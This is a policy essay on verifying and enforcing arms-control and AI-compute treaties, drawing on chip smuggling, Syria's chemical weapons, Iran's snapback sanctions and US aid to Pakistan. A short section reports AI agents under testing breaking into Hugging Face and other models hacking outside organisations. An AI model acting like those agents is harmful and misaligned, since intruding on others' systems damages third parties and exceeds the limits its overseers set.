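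In the largest case, in March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro and two others with diverting servers to China through a company in South-East Asia that had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. They alleged that after the real servers had left, the group set out dummies for inspectors to count. A secretariat that only counted servers would be fooled in the same way, so its inspectors would have to run computations on a sample of the chips.

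Chips are easier to trace than centrifuge parts because few companies make them and each has a serial number. A transit state can therefore help control the trade at modest cost. Malaysia, where the parts for Libya had passed as oil equipment, enacted a strategic trade law in 2010 and began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025.

China is in a different position, because these are American rules and Chinese law does not forbid the imports. A Chinese company with smuggled chips would be afraid to declare them to a secretariat the United States helps run, since the serial numbers could expose its suppliers. Beijing might then leave the chips out of its inventory and plead ignorance if inspectors found them. The two governments could avoid this with an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date, although Washington would be forgiving crimes it is still prosecuting.

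### When an AI system acts without orders

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The International Bar Association's *AI accountability* reports that Meta and Anthropic also disclosed that summer that their models had inadvertently hacked other organisations during tests. No state ordered the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI was not exercising governmental powers, so under the Commission's articles the break-in was not an act of the United States. Because Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, the case was largely a matter for American law.

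If the victim had been a foreign ministry, the United States would have had a duty to make a reasonable effort to prevent the intrusion, and to stop it once officials knew. The foreign government could have asked what rules applied to such tests and who enforced them. To obtain compensation, it would have had to show that better regulation would have prevented the damage. The United States could have replied that the duty is not settled law for computer networks, since a UN group of experts listed it among voluntary norms in 2015, or that nobody foresaw the incident. The second argument will be weaker next time, because the standard of diligence rises with knowledge of the risk. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps remain in legal liability for AI agents, especially for model developers, and a foreign government could cite them as evidence of poor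 regulation.

The answer would change if a government agency had been running the agents. A state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their instructions, and it would be odd for the state to have a stronger defence when software, rather than an official, exceeded them.

### Making knowledge irrelevant

A treaty can avoid the argument about what a government knew. Under the reference agreement, each state could promise that no undeclared run would take place on its territory, instead of promising to try to prevent one. A hidden run would then be a breach whoever ordered it. Suppose inspectors detect a hidden run with probability 0.9, and in 30 per cent of those cases the accuser can prove that the government knew. If a penalty requires that proof, the chance of punishment is 0.27, and the penalty has to exceed 3.7 times the gain to deter a government that keeps the gain even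 when punished. If the run alone is enough, the penalty has to exceed only 1.1 times the gain.

Governments might refuse to accept punishment for a company's deception, so the treaty could waive the penalty for a state that reports the training run promptly, stops it, gives inspectors access to the site and staff, and prosecutes those responsible. Pakistan, which refused access to Khan and pardoned him within a day, would not have qualified for the waiver.

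## Getting a violation judged when a great power protects the violator

Once an accuser has proof against a named state, someone still has to judge the case, and in most treaties the judges are other governments. A great power protecting the accused can keep investigators out or end their inquiry, stop the governing body from blaming anyone, or let the blame stand but block the penalties. Intervening early is usually easier to justify, because a government that shuts down an inquiry can say it objects to the methods, while one that vetoes sanctions after a public finding is plainly defending a culprit.

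In the Security Council, one permanent member can block a judgment against a violator. Elsewhere, a patron needs allies, or at least cautious colleagues. The IAEA's Board must report a state to the Council once it finds "non-compliance", which gives members a reason to avoid the word. Mutalov (2025), in *UN Security Council's Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation*, describes how the Board left it out of a resolution on North Korea in February 1993, despite overwhelming evidence, because members did not want to escalate the dispute. North Korea still announced that it was leaving the NPT, and in April the Board found it in non-compliance.

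### Syria's chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area in the suburbs of Damascus. Hundreds of people died, and the US government put the number at 1,429. UN inspectors confirmed the sarin, but their mandate was to establish only whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them. The Syrian government blamed the rebels, and Russia backed its account.

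The United States threatened air strikes. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead, and on 14 September the two powers agreed terms in Geneva. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Security Council unanimously endorsed the plan in resolution 2118. Under the resolution, if Syria did not comply, the Council would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and the use of force. But any such measures would require another vote, and Russia could veto them.

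Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them had left the country by June 2014, in the middle of a civil war. An American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralized about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous chemicals at sea, and plants in Europe and the United States dealt with most of the rest. The OPCW announced in January 2016 that the declared stockpile was gone. Russia's protection of Syria helped, because Russia wanted to prevent the strikes and had enough influence over President Bashar al-Assad to make him give up the chemicals instead.

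The attacks continued. From April 2014, helicopters dropped barrels of chlorine on rebel-held towns. Syria didn't have to declare its chlorine, which has many civilian uses, but using it as a weapon breaks the convention. In August 2015 the Council, with Russia's vote, created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a UN-OPCW team with the power to name those responsible. In 2016 the team blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for a mustard gas attack. On 4 April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. The team blamed the government again, partly because the sarin contained traces that matched Syria's stockpile.

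Russia vetoed five draft resolutions on these attacks during 2017.

| Date | Draft resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Sanctions over the chlorine attacks (China also vetoed) | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 April | Condemn the Khan Shaykhun attack and demand cooperation with investigators | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 24 October | Renew the joint investigation for a year | 11 | 2 | 2 |
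| 16 November | Renew it, second attempt | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 17 November | Renew it for 30 days | 12 | 2 | 1 |

Russia complained that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on samples and witnesses from rebel territory. They had stayed away for safety reasons, and a neutral government could have raised the same objection. But Russia cast its October veto two days before the team published its finding on the sarin. Russia's own proposal to renew the team's mandate, which would have made the team redo that investigation, won only four votes.

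All five drafts had the nine votes they needed, so without the vetoes the inquiry would have continued and the sanctions would have passed with exactly nine votes. It's much less clear that UN sanctions would have stopped Assad, because his government was fighting for survival and was already under heavy American and European sanctions.

### What the OPCW's members could do by majority vote

No member of the OPCW has a veto. On 27 June 2018, members voted 82 to 24, with 71 votes needed for a two-thirds majority, to let the agency's staff identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Russia and China voted against it, and Russia argued that members were taking over the Security Council's job. The team set up to do this later blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks near Ltamenah in March 2017, one at Saraqib in 2018, and the chlorine attack that killed 43 people in Douma in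 April 2018.

In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used in the Ltamenah attacks, and Syria ignored the deadline. On 21 April 2021 member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organization, which they had never done to a state before.

The majority therefore restored what Russia had taken away in 2017, an official finding of who was responsible. That finding gave prosecutors evidence and made Syria's denials harder to repeat. But the OPCW could not freeze assets or order an embargo, and Syria lost little more than its vote among the 193 members. The first finding came three years after the attacks, and the suspension a year after that. Inspectors got wide access only after rebels drove Assad from power in December 2024. The OPCW had information on more than 100 possible weapons sites,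 while Assad's government had declared 27.

### A trigger designed to defeat the veto

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to keep its uranium below 3.67 per cent enrichment and hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas. In return, the others would lift most of their nuclear sanctions. Western governments wanted the UN's sanctions to come back if Iran cheated, but expected Russia or China to veto their return. The negotiators therefore wrote a mechanism called snapback into Security Council resolution 2231. Galbraith (2021) calls it a "trigger termination", a clause that lets somebody other than the Council end all or part of a resolution.

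Sievers and Daws (2021), who wrote a handbook on the Council's procedure, explain how it works:

1. A party to the deal takes its complaint to the Joint Commission, where all the parties sit. The commission has 15 days, unless they agree to extend the time, and further stages may follow.
2. If the complaint remains unresolved, the party can notify the Security Council that it believes there is "significant non-performance".
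3. Within 30 days the Council must vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
4. Unless that resolution passes, the old sanctions return at the end of the thirtieth day.

Normally a patron could veto a proposal to restore sanctions. Here the proposal is to leave them off, so a veto brings them back. Sanctions also return if the proposal gets fewer than nine votes, so the Council's elected members can influence the outcome too.

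The first attempt to use snapback failed because governments disagreed about who could start it. President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the limits. Washington nevertheless tried to trigger snapback in August 2020. In a memorandum that the United Nations circulated that year, the United States argued that the resolution named it as a participant, and that leaving a non-binding political deal could not remove a right under a Council resolution. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed, the Council's president did nothing, and the sanctions stayed off. A nearly automatic mechanism therefore still depends on other governments accepting that it was validly triggered.

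France, Germany and Britain, known as the E3, had a better claim because they had never left the deal. Iran had begun to exceed the limits in 2019. By May 2025 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent and had more than 40 times the permitted stockpile, according to the E3 letter in the UK government's *Iran nuclear* (2025). Snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025. The E3 offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed negotiations and addressed the most urgent concerns about its programme. Iran did not take up the offer, and the E3 notified the Council on 28 August.

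On 19 September, the resolution to keep sanctions on Iran lifted got four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. It was five votes short of passing, so no permanent member needed to veto it. A week later, the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for more time by the same margin. The sanctions came back on 27 September.

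### The legal argument over snapback

Russia set out its case before the trigger, in a letter of 11 August 2025 from its chargé d'affaires at the UN, Polyanskiy (2025). Its main procedural argument was that a state may notify the Council only after exhausting the deal's own dispute procedure, and that nobody had properly started it. The deal didn't say when the 15 days began, whether weekends counted, or how a complaint moved from one stage to the next. Russia said the parties had to fix these gaps by consensus first.

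Russia's other main argument was that the accusers had broken the deal themselves, and that a state that breaks an agreement cannot claim rights under it. The United States had withdrawn, and the E3 had kept sanctions that they were supposed to lift in October 2023. Iran had waited a year after the American withdrawal before reducing its compliance, and the deal allowed a party with an unresolved complaint to stop meeting its own commitments.

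The E3 replied that resolution 2231 requires only a notification from a participant that believes there is significant non-performance. They had also opened the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020, as the deal's coordinator confirmed at the time, and then spent years negotiating.

The wording favours the E3 on procedure. If every party had to agree before a complaint could begin, Iran or Russia could block it, and the negotiators would have worked hard to remove one veto while leaving another in place. Russia has a stronger case about the E3's conduct. In their letter, the E3 claim that they complied continuously, but they don't mention the sanctions they kept in 2023. They could answer that Iran was already far over its limits, but each side was by then excusing its own breach by pointing to an earlier one.

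No court has settled the matter. China, Iran and Russia hold that the resolution expired on 18 October 2025 and that its expiry removed the Iranian nuclear question from the Council's agenda. The E3 hold that the old sanctions had already returned by then and still bind every state. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) lists the letters in which both sides repeated these positions until the end of the year.

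### What the patrons could still block

The sanctions needed a committee to run them and experts to report violations, and both depended on the Council's cooperation. In 2026, members could not agree on who should chair the Council's committees, partly because of the argument over the Iran committee. By August the delay had lasted eight months, the longest in the Council's history, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026). In March, when the United States held the presidency, it tried to put the Iran committee's regular report on the month's programme. Russia and China objected, so the Council adopted no programme and the United States held the meeting under an informal plan, as Security Council Report describes. In June the Council voted 11 to 2 to hold another meeting on Iran, which was possible because the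 veto doesn't apply to procedural votes.

The IAEA's Board then sent the Council a new case. The Board had found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, over uranium traces at undeclared sites, but did not report it to the Council until 9 September 2026, when 23 members voted for a referral, three voted against and eight abstained. It was the first such referral in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran blamed any non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The attacks may explain why inspectors could not enter the damaged buildings, but the questions about the uranium traces arose before them.

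After the previous referral, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and then imposed several rounds of sanctions, with Russian and Chinese votes. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls action unlikely this time, because Russia and China opposed the referral. Russia's interests have changed since 2006. According to VOA, the US government's official broadcaster, Washington accuses Russia of breaching the restored resolutions by buying Iranian ballistic missiles and by sending Iran attack helicopters in January 2026. If that is right, Russia is protecting its own trade as well as Iran. But the American exit and the air strikes also gave Moscow and Beijing arguments they did not have in 2006.

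On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the expert panel's mandate for a year. Eleven Council members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, according to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The panel had never started work, because the Council had not approved any of the experts the Secretary-General proposed. China's ambassador said the Council had finished with the Iranian issue and that reviving it would hinder diplomacy, according to China Daily's *China, Russia veto Iran sanctions panel extension at UN* (2026). France replied that snapback had restored the panel along with the sanctions, so the Council was obliged to deal with its mandate, as Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports.

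Snapback therefore got around the veto once, on the decision to restore sanctions. The negotiators had not reversed the default for the later decisions on chairs, experts and mandates, so Russia and China could still block those by refusing to agree. Governments that accept the sanctions still apply them, and Washington now wants to set up a monitoring body with other countries, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026). Russia blocked the North Korea panel in the same way in 2024, and several governments replaced it with their own team.

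Something similar happened at the World Trade Organization. A losing state can't block a ruling there, because members adopt it unless every one of them, including the winner, objects. But the United States refused to approve new appeal judges. Since December 2019 there have been too few to hear a case, so a state that loses can avoid a binding result by appealing.

### Western governments and their partners

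The United States, like Russia and China, has protected a violator. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing several thousand people. Iraq was then fighting Iran with help from Western governments and Moscow. American diplomats suggested that Iran shared the blame, and in May the Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons in the war without naming Iraq as the user.

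The United States has shielded Israel's nuclear programme for much longer. American scientists visited the reactor at Dimona during the 1960s, though Israel controlled what they saw. In September 1969 President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding. As historians reconstruct it, Israel would not test or announce a bomb, and Washington would stop pressing it to sign the NPT. The American visits to Dimona then ended. In 1981 the Security Council, with American support, called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to the IAEA, but nothing followed when Israel refused. In 2009 the IAEA's member states narrowly passed a resolution expressing concern about Israel's nuclear capabilities. A year later, after American lobbying, they rejected a similar one by 51 votes to 46.

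Unlike Syria and Iran, Israel never joined the NPT, so it cannot violate it. American protection has mostly kept Israel from being examined at all. A possible exception followed 22 September 1979, when an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern ocean, of the kind a nuclear explosion makes. Many intelligence analysts suspected an Israeli test, perhaps with South African help. Such a test would have broken the 1963 test ban treaty, which Israel had joined, and American law would have required President Jimmy Carter to cut off aid. A White House panel concluded that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion. The evidence is still disputed, but the administration had strong reasons to prefer that conclusion.

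States outside the Western alliances are therefore somewhat sceptical of accusations that a great power is shielding a violator. Some of the 34 states that abstained on suspending Syria may have doubted that the same majority would ever vote to punish an American partner.

### When the accused is the United States or China

The United States and China, the two states most able to violate the reference agreement, are permanent members of the Security Council, so each could veto sanctions against itself without another power's protection. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions. A snapback clause would not solve this problem. The permanent members gave up a veto over sanctions on Iran in 2015, but here Washington and Beijing would have to give up a veto over sanctions on themselves. Enforcement would then depend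 on other countries applying those sanctions to the two largest economies in the world.

Majority voting could still produce a finding. The two governments could appoint a panel of five, one from each side and three from other countries, and agree in advance to accept its account of the facts. China would worry about who those three were, because it was on the losing side of the OPCW vote in 2018 and many of the countries with relevant expertise are American allies. Each government could be allowed to veto candidates, but a neutral official would have to fill any seat left empty for more than a month. Otherwise either side could disable the panel by never agreeing to anyone, as happened to the Iran experts. A finding would not by itself punish the violator, but it would help third countries decide whether to keep supplying chip-making equipment or hosting the violator's data centres.

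An automatic penalty would remove the need for a vote, but the choice of trigger matters a great deal. If every first alarm in the earlier example of 200 data centres triggered a penalty, most of the sites punished would be compliant. Refusal of access is a better trigger because nobody has to interpret it. The treaty could impose a specified penalty if inspectors are still outside a site ten days after a request, unless both governments agree to stop it. Russia's objections to snapback suggest that the drafters would also have to settle questions such as who may start the clock, which days count, and whether an accuser in breach of its own duties can still use the procedure. An access trigger would punish refusal to admit inspectors rather than the violation itself, so a host could escape the penalty by letting them in and hiding the evidence.

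The monitoring should continue by default too. If inspectors need a new mandate every year, and there is a 20 per cent chance each time that one government blocks it, their chance of getting through five renewals is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If the mandate instead continues until both governments vote to end it, neither can end it alone. A government could still withhold its share of the money, so both should pay several years in advance.

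The remaining option is reciprocal suspension, which neither a veto nor an outvoted minority can block. If China hid a training run, the United States could stop letting Chinese monitors observe some of its own. The law of treaties already allows this after a material breach. But suspension is only a restorative measure in Iklé's sense, so it would do little to deter cheating, and it reduces the warning that the agreement exists to provide. It can also escalate, as it did under the Iran deal, when Iran described its enrichment as a lawful response to the American exit and the E3 treated the same enrichment as the breach. The parties could limit the damage by fixing the size of a permitted suspension, for example one site for each site closed to inspectors, and by ending it automatically once access resumes.

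### When a smaller state has a patron

A wider agreement would also cover countries that host large clusters without being great powers. OpenAI and its partners announced in 2025 that they would build a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. The same year, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train models on rented servers. If such a host broke the rules, its position would be closer to Syria's, because the Security Council could lawfully punish it unless a patron used its veto.

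The other members would have more leverage over a host than the OPCW had over Assad, who didn't need anything the OPCW could withhold. A host keeps needing new chips, spare parts and software, and a handful of companies in a few countries provide most of them. The members could agree that a majority vote to suspend a host also suspends those exports to it. This would work better against a client of China than against a client of the United States, because American companies design most of the chips and Washington could keep issuing export licences.

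The patron may also have a different motive under an AI agreement. Russia protected Assad because he was an ally, and Assad's government carried out the chemical attacks itself. A great power that defends a country hosting an undeclared cluster may be defending a training run by one of its own companies. The treaty should therefore count a run against the state whose company ordered it as well as the state where the chips are. Otherwise the United States or China could move its largest undeclared runs to a friendly country and let that country take the blame.

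## Choosing a response when other interests compete

Once the parties accept that a state has broken an agreement, they have to decide how to respond, and most responses damage something else they want. The table lists the responses roughly from least to most damaging to those other interests.

| Response | Cost to the enforcer | Other interests at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation: privately asking the violator to explain or stop | Time, while the violation continues | Few, though the questions may reveal what the enforcer knows |
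| Public accusation | Credibility, if the evidence turns out to be wrong | Secret sources, and any talks under way with the violator |
| Restorative measures: resuming what the agreement had limited | The price of the weapons or tests it had given up | The support of states that still keep the agreement |
| Reciprocal suspension: withholding a duty owed to the violator, such as admitting its inspectors | Less information, because the violator will probably do the same | Other agreements that depend on the same inspections |
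| Trade denial: export bans, sanctions or aid cuts | Lost sales and influence | Supplies from the violator, and relations with its trading partners |
| Punitive rearmament | Years of higher military spending | Domestic programmes, and neighbours who feel threatened |
| Force | Lives, money and the risk of a wider war | Energy supplies, alliances and inspectors' access |

Not every response is available in every case. As Roberts points out, the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and would not rebuild them to answer a Russian violation. Under the US-China reference agreement, the restorative measure would be a matching undeclared training run by the United States. This would be cheap, since American companies train large models anyway, but it would deter little. Cutting off chip sales or paying for a much larger build-up of computing power would hurt China more, but would also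 cost the United States more.

A rough rule for the enforcer is to respond only if the benefit of responding, B, is greater than the direct loss, C, plus the expected loss of the violator's cooperation on other matters. If that cooperation is worth V and the enforcer has a chance q of losing it, the condition is B > C + qV. Suppose two states commit the same violation, and in both cases B is 10, C is 2 and q is 0.3. If the violator's cooperation is worth 40, the expected total loss from responding is 14, so the enforcer lets the violation pass. If it is worth only 5, the expected total loss is 3.5, so the enforcer responds.

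### Pakistan, 1979 to 1990

American policy toward Pakistan in the 1980s followed this pattern closely. Pakistan had never joined the NPT, so the United States was enforcing its own laws rather than a treaty. The first of these laws, the Symington amendment of 1976, barred aid to countries outside the NPT that began enriching uranium for weapons, as the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) explains. President Carter suspended aid under it in April 1979 because Pakistan was secretly building the enrichment plant at Kahuta that Khan ran.

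That December, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed to send weapons to the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. *Pakistan-U.S. Relations* (Gupta, 2002) reports that Pakistan turned down $400 million from Carter in 1980, accepted $3.2 billion over five years from the Reagan administration in 1981, and signed a six-year, $4 billion package in 1986. Yearly aid rose from about $60 million in 1979 to more than $600 million in the mid-1980s, according to The News International's *A chronology of US aid suspension to Pakistan*. To make the aid legal, Congress waived the Symington amendment for five years, on condition that aid would stop if Pakistan tested a nuclear weapon.

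American officials knew Pakistan's nuclear programme was continuing. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) describes a review in August 1984 that presented a "stark choice" between accepting the programme and ending the security relationship. Kenneth Adelman, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted Reagan to threaten an aid cut if Pakistan enriched uranium above 5 per cent, a level suitable for power reactors. Reagan wrote to Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, that enriching above this level would have serious implications for the relationship, but he did not explicitly threaten to cut aid. Zia did not mention the 5 per cent limit in his reply.

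Congress passed two more laws in 1985. The Solarz Amendment required aid to be cut off if a recipient government or its agents tried to smuggle nuclear weapons materials out of the United States. The Pressler Amendment, a later form of which appears in *22 USC 2375*, allowed aid only if the president certified in writing each year that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. An earlier draft would also have required him to certify that Pakistan was not developing a device. Under the version that passed, Pakistan could do everything short of finishing a bomb and still receive aid. Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* argues that the amendment was really meant to keep aid flowing.

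According to a press account from the time, *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, Reagan gave the certification in October 1986 although American intelligence reported dramatic progress toward a weapon. In July 1987 customs agents arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani trying to buy a special steel for centrifuges and beryllium for bombs. A few weeks later, a senior American diplomat told Zia that Kahuta had apparently enriched uranium above 90 per cent. Zia replied that Washington would have to accept his word that it had not.

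Adelman urged Reagan to apply the Solarz amendment and delay the certification. The State Department objected that a quarrel with Pakistan would weaken Reagan's position in talks with Moscow on Afghanistan. In December 1987 a jury convicted Pervez, and on the same day Reagan certified again that Pakistan had no nuclear device. The following month he waived the Symington and Solarz amendments. The White House (1988) explained that cutting aid would harm American strategic interests, destabilize South Asia and probably fail to stop the nuclear programme.

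The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. President George H. W. Bush still certified Pakistan that October, and in March 1990 he waived the Symington amendment for another year. He declined to certify Pakistan in October 1990, and most economic aid and all military aid stopped. The Christian Science Monitor's *US Nuclear Concerns Endanger Pakistan Aid* reported that about $500 million was at stake, and that the administration was asking Congress for six more months of aid even as it refused to certify Pakistan.

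### What the waivers cost

The timing strongly suggests that competing priorities had delayed the penalty, since Pakistan had apparently passed the 5 per cent limit years earlier. But Pakistan's programme had also advanced by 1990, and a crisis with India over Kashmir had made a Pakistani bomb more alarming. Either development could have made certification harder even if Soviet troops had stayed.

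Rabinowitz and Miller argue in *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* that Washington tried to stop Pakistan from getting the bomb, then tried to prevent testing and further weapons work, contrary to the common view that it did little. Pakistan did not test until May 1998. American aid may have encouraged restraint in the 1980s, but it can't explain why Pakistan waited another eight years after the aid ended.

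An earlier cut-off probably would not have stopped the programme either. The cut-off in 1990 did not, and by then the United States had little left to withhold. It also led to a lasting dispute over 71 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered and never received, which Washington settled in 1998 for about $325 million in cash and $140 million in goods. Epstein and Kronstadt (2012), in *Pakistan*, report that many Pakistanis felt the United States had used their country and dropped it. Withdrawing aid when the war ended made the nuclear law look like a pretext, which probably weakened American influence over Pakistan further.

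The three laws also show that removing the power to waive a penalty still leaves discretion over whether the penalty applies. Presidents could waive the Symington and Solarz amendments by declaring that aid served the national interest or security. The Pressler Amendment had no waiver, so to keep aid flowing they had to certify that Pakistan had no bomb. They did so for five years, relying on a narrow reading of "possess". A waiver might have done less harm, because it would have acknowledged the violation.

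### Force as enforcement

Force seems not to require sustained political will, because a single attack can destroy equipment that took years to build. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor, which France had supplied to Iraq. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and the IAEA had not found it in violation. Israel attacked because it predicted that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb.

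Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Iraq was inefficient, yet a decade later it was close to being able to make a weapon. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at the main nuclear site.

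Defenders of the strike can point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Critics answer that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and that France would probably have cut off its fuel if Iraq had misused it. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* describes political support for a weapon before the attack as "inconsistent at best". Nobody can know whether Saddam would have started a weapons programme anyway. But the attack made the programme harder to monitor, because Iraq moved the work to places inspectors did not visit.

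Iran's programme was much larger when Israel attacked it on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the bombing later that month. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials said the damage had stopped enrichment. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, killing the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The new war also hit nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

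Before the first attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The agency and Western governments believe most of it survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not done so for 17 months and had not returned to any of the sites bombed in 2025.

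Even a small error in the estimate of what survived would matter. The stockpile contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms as roughly enough for one weapon. If a tenth of the stockpile were missing, Iran could enrich it further and have enough for a bomb.

Inspectors also lost the chance to inspect a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. In November 2026, Iran told the agency that monitoring talks could not go ahead under American threats of further attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West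 presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran may be using the threats as an excuse, but a state that expects another attack has a real reason to hide what remains.

The case for the strikes is that they did physical damage that years of sanctions had not, and gave Iran's government time to change course or accept a deal. But they also gave Iran a stronger motive to build a bomb and left outsiders knowing less about its uranium. The war endangered other interests too, by sharply reducing shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes can halt a programme temporarily while driving it underground and creating a false sense of security. Iran's programme has plainly suffered a severe setback, but whether the strikes prevented a bomb depends on what Iran does with uranium that nobody can now inspect.

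Some proposals for AI agreements include using force against data centres, but if the United States or China did this to the other, it would risk nuclear war. The two countries are much more likely to argue over trade.

### Bargaining over AI chips

Trade denial is the obvious American response to a Chinese violation, because China's AI developers want American chips. In 2025 and 2026 the United States repeatedly changed its rules on selling them to China, often while negotiating over other issues.

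| Date | American decision | What else was at stake |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Required licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to meet earlier limits | A rapidly escalating tariff war |
| July 2025 | Promised Nvidia the licences | Chinese exports of rare earth magnets |
| August 2025 | Agreed to license sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue | Federal revenue and Nvidia's Chinese market |
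| September 2025 | Extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms | China answered with new rare earth controls in October |
| November 2025 | Suspended the September rule for a year | China suspended its October controls |
| December 2025 | Said it would allow sales of the much more powerful H200, for a 25 per cent share | Federal revenue and Nvidia's Chinese market |
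| January 2026 | Began considering H200 licences case by case instead of presuming refusal | Conditions on testing, security and the number of chips |
| 16 November 2026 | Tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips | The Shenzhen summit three days later |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick openly described the July 2025 decision as part of the deal on magnets. Officials also argued that selling some chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, so they were not simply trading security for minerals. Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20 because it wanted to support Chinese chipmakers.

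The September 2026 summit between China and the United States covered AI along with several other issues. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists the AI incident channel alongside a two-month extension of the trade truce, rare earth shipments, Chinese purchases of at least 10 million tonnes of American coal, controls on fentanyl ingredients and better communication between the two militaries.

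This history makes cutting off chip sales an awkward penalty. If Washington has traded access to chips for rare earths, withdrawing that access after a hidden training run would reopen the rare earth deal. It would also cost Nvidia sales and the US government its share of the revenue. Still, Washington can threaten to cut off sales only if it allows some in the first place. The threat would be more credible if the two governments agreed to make those sales conditional on compliance with the AI agreement and to keep them out of other deals.

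### Whether AI would come first

AI's importance could make governments less willing to overlook a violation for the sake of coal or tariffs. If American officials believed that a hidden Chinese training run threatened their country's security, B in the earlier rule would be large, and few other interests would outweigh it. Washington pressed Moscow about the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk for years, partly because it cared about the military balance as much as Moscow did.

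But the same belief would make each government more protective of the companies it depends on, as the United States protected Pakistan during the Afghan war. Each might then pursue the other's violations while excusing those at home, and justify this by citing the other's leniency.

The secrecy of commercial AI work would make this easier. In the Pervez case, a public trial produced evidence that the administration could not ignore, even though it waived the penalty. An agreement could have a similar effect by requiring each government to give the secretariat its investigation file, with trade secrets removed, on any suspicious run by its own companies.

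### Fixing the response in advance

One remedy is to agree on the response before anyone knows who will break the rules or what else will be at stake. Pakistan's case suggests that a fixed response should start small. During the Pervez affair, Representative James Leach argued that the Solarz amendment put so much pressure on the administration that a waiver was "virtually inevitable". He suggested intermediate sanctions, such as a partial aid cut.

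In the earlier example, the full response had a benefit of 10 but cost 14. Suppose a partial response has a benefit of 4, a direct cost of 0.5 and a 5 per cent chance of losing cooperation worth 40. Its expected cost is 2.5, so the enforcer would go ahead. Under the reference agreement, a first undeclared run might bring a year of extra inspections at the site, and a second might stop chip deliveries to the company responsible. A rich company might treat a small, predictable penalty as a fee, so the penalty would have to rise quickly with each violation and with the size of the run.

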